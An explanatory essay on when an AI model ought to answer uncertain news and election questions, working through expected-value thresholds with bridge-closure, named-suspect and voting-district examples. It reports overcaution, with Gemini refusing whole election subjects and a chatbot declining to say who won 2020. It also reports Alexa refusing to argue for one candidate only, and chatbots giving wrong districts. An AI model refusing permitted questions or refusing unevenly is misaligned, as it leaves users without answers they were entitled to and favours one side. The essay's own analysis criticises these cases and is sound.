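Suppose a user asks whether a protest has closed a bridge, and the assistant is 60% sure that it has. Telling her so saves her 30 minutes in traffic if the bridge is closed, but sends her on a needless 10-minute detour if it's open. The assistant should tell her, because doing so saves time on average whenever the probability of a closure is above 10/40, or 25%. At 60%, it saves her an average of 14 minutes.

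Now suppose she asks who shot a politician, and the assistant is 95% sure of a name that police have not released. If the benefit of learning the name a few hours early is 1 and the harm of accusing an innocent man is 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, so the assistant should not give the name. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but even if the harm were only 100 times the benefit, the assistant would need to be 99% sure.

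| | Bridge closure | Named suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the answer is right | 60% | 95% |
| Benefit if right | 30 minutes saved | 1 |
| Harm if wrong | 10 minutes lost | 1,000 |
| Probability needed to answer | 25% | 99.9% |
| Decision | Answer | Don't name him |

The assistant should answer the question it is less sure about, because so much less depends on a mistake.

The same rule applies to the district errors the Post reported. Suppose the right district saves a voter a five-minute lookup, and the wrong one leads her to spend an hour reading about candidates she can't vote for. The assistant would need to be about 92% sure of the district before naming it. The chatbots that named a district were right 78% of the time, so they should have linked to the state's lookup tool instead.

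Instead of giving a full answer or declining, an assistant can refer the user to another source. If the user in the first example spends two minutes checking the city's live traffic map, she learns whether the bridge is open. That saves her 16 minutes on average, slightly more than the assistant's answer alone. But if only one user in four opens the link and the others learn nothing, the average saving falls to four minutes. It's better to report the likely closure and add the link.

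An assistant has more reason to wait when better evidence is coming. In Full Fact's trial, most of the major errors came before the charity had published its fact check. But someone who asks at 7:40 p.m. whether the polls close at eight can't wait for a better answer, and even an accurate referral is little use if she needs 20 minutes to find the page.

A reasonable objection to the rule is that it weighs benefits to some people against harms to others. The user learns a suspect's name, but the man named is harmed if the identification is wrong. With enough curious users, the total benefit of naming him could outweigh that harm under this rule. Most people would still think it wrong to accuse him on weak evidence, so protecting private individuals works better as a fixed limit than as one more factor to weigh.

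### What people do after a refusal

Someone who doesn't get an answer may look for one somewhere worse. Huo reports that chatbots failed less often than search engine results in the propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, so "try a web search" isn't necessarily safer advice. A well-designed assistant can also help voters. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a conventional digital guide or a chatbot that drew on the official guide, and found benefits from the chatbot.

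This is a strong objection to refusing whole subjects, as Gemini did, but a weak one to sending people to a specific page, since the county's website is no worse a source for a voter's polling place. The page must be current, though. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated pages and old PDFs on their own sites, because both assistants and voters may rely on them.

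For other events, the official source may be a party to the dispute, such as a police department whose officer has shot someone. The assistant should then also link to independent reporting.

Refusals can also favour one party. In September 2024 Amazon's Alexa gave some users reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to do the same for Donald Trump. Amazon called it an error and fixed it. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at MIT have since found that election answers can vary from user to user, but considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

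Unequal refusal rates aren't enough to show bias. A governing party has more ministers and officials who might resign or be accused of something, so a cautious rule will apply to it more often. Reversing the parties is a better test here too. If an assistant reports an allegation against a Democratic candidate based on one newspaper story, it should report a similar allegation against a Republican with the same sourcing.

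That test wouldn't catch a refusal that treats both parties alike but helps only one. For example, a chatbot that won't say who won the 2020 election gives Democrats and Republicans the same reply, but only the side that disputes the result benefits.
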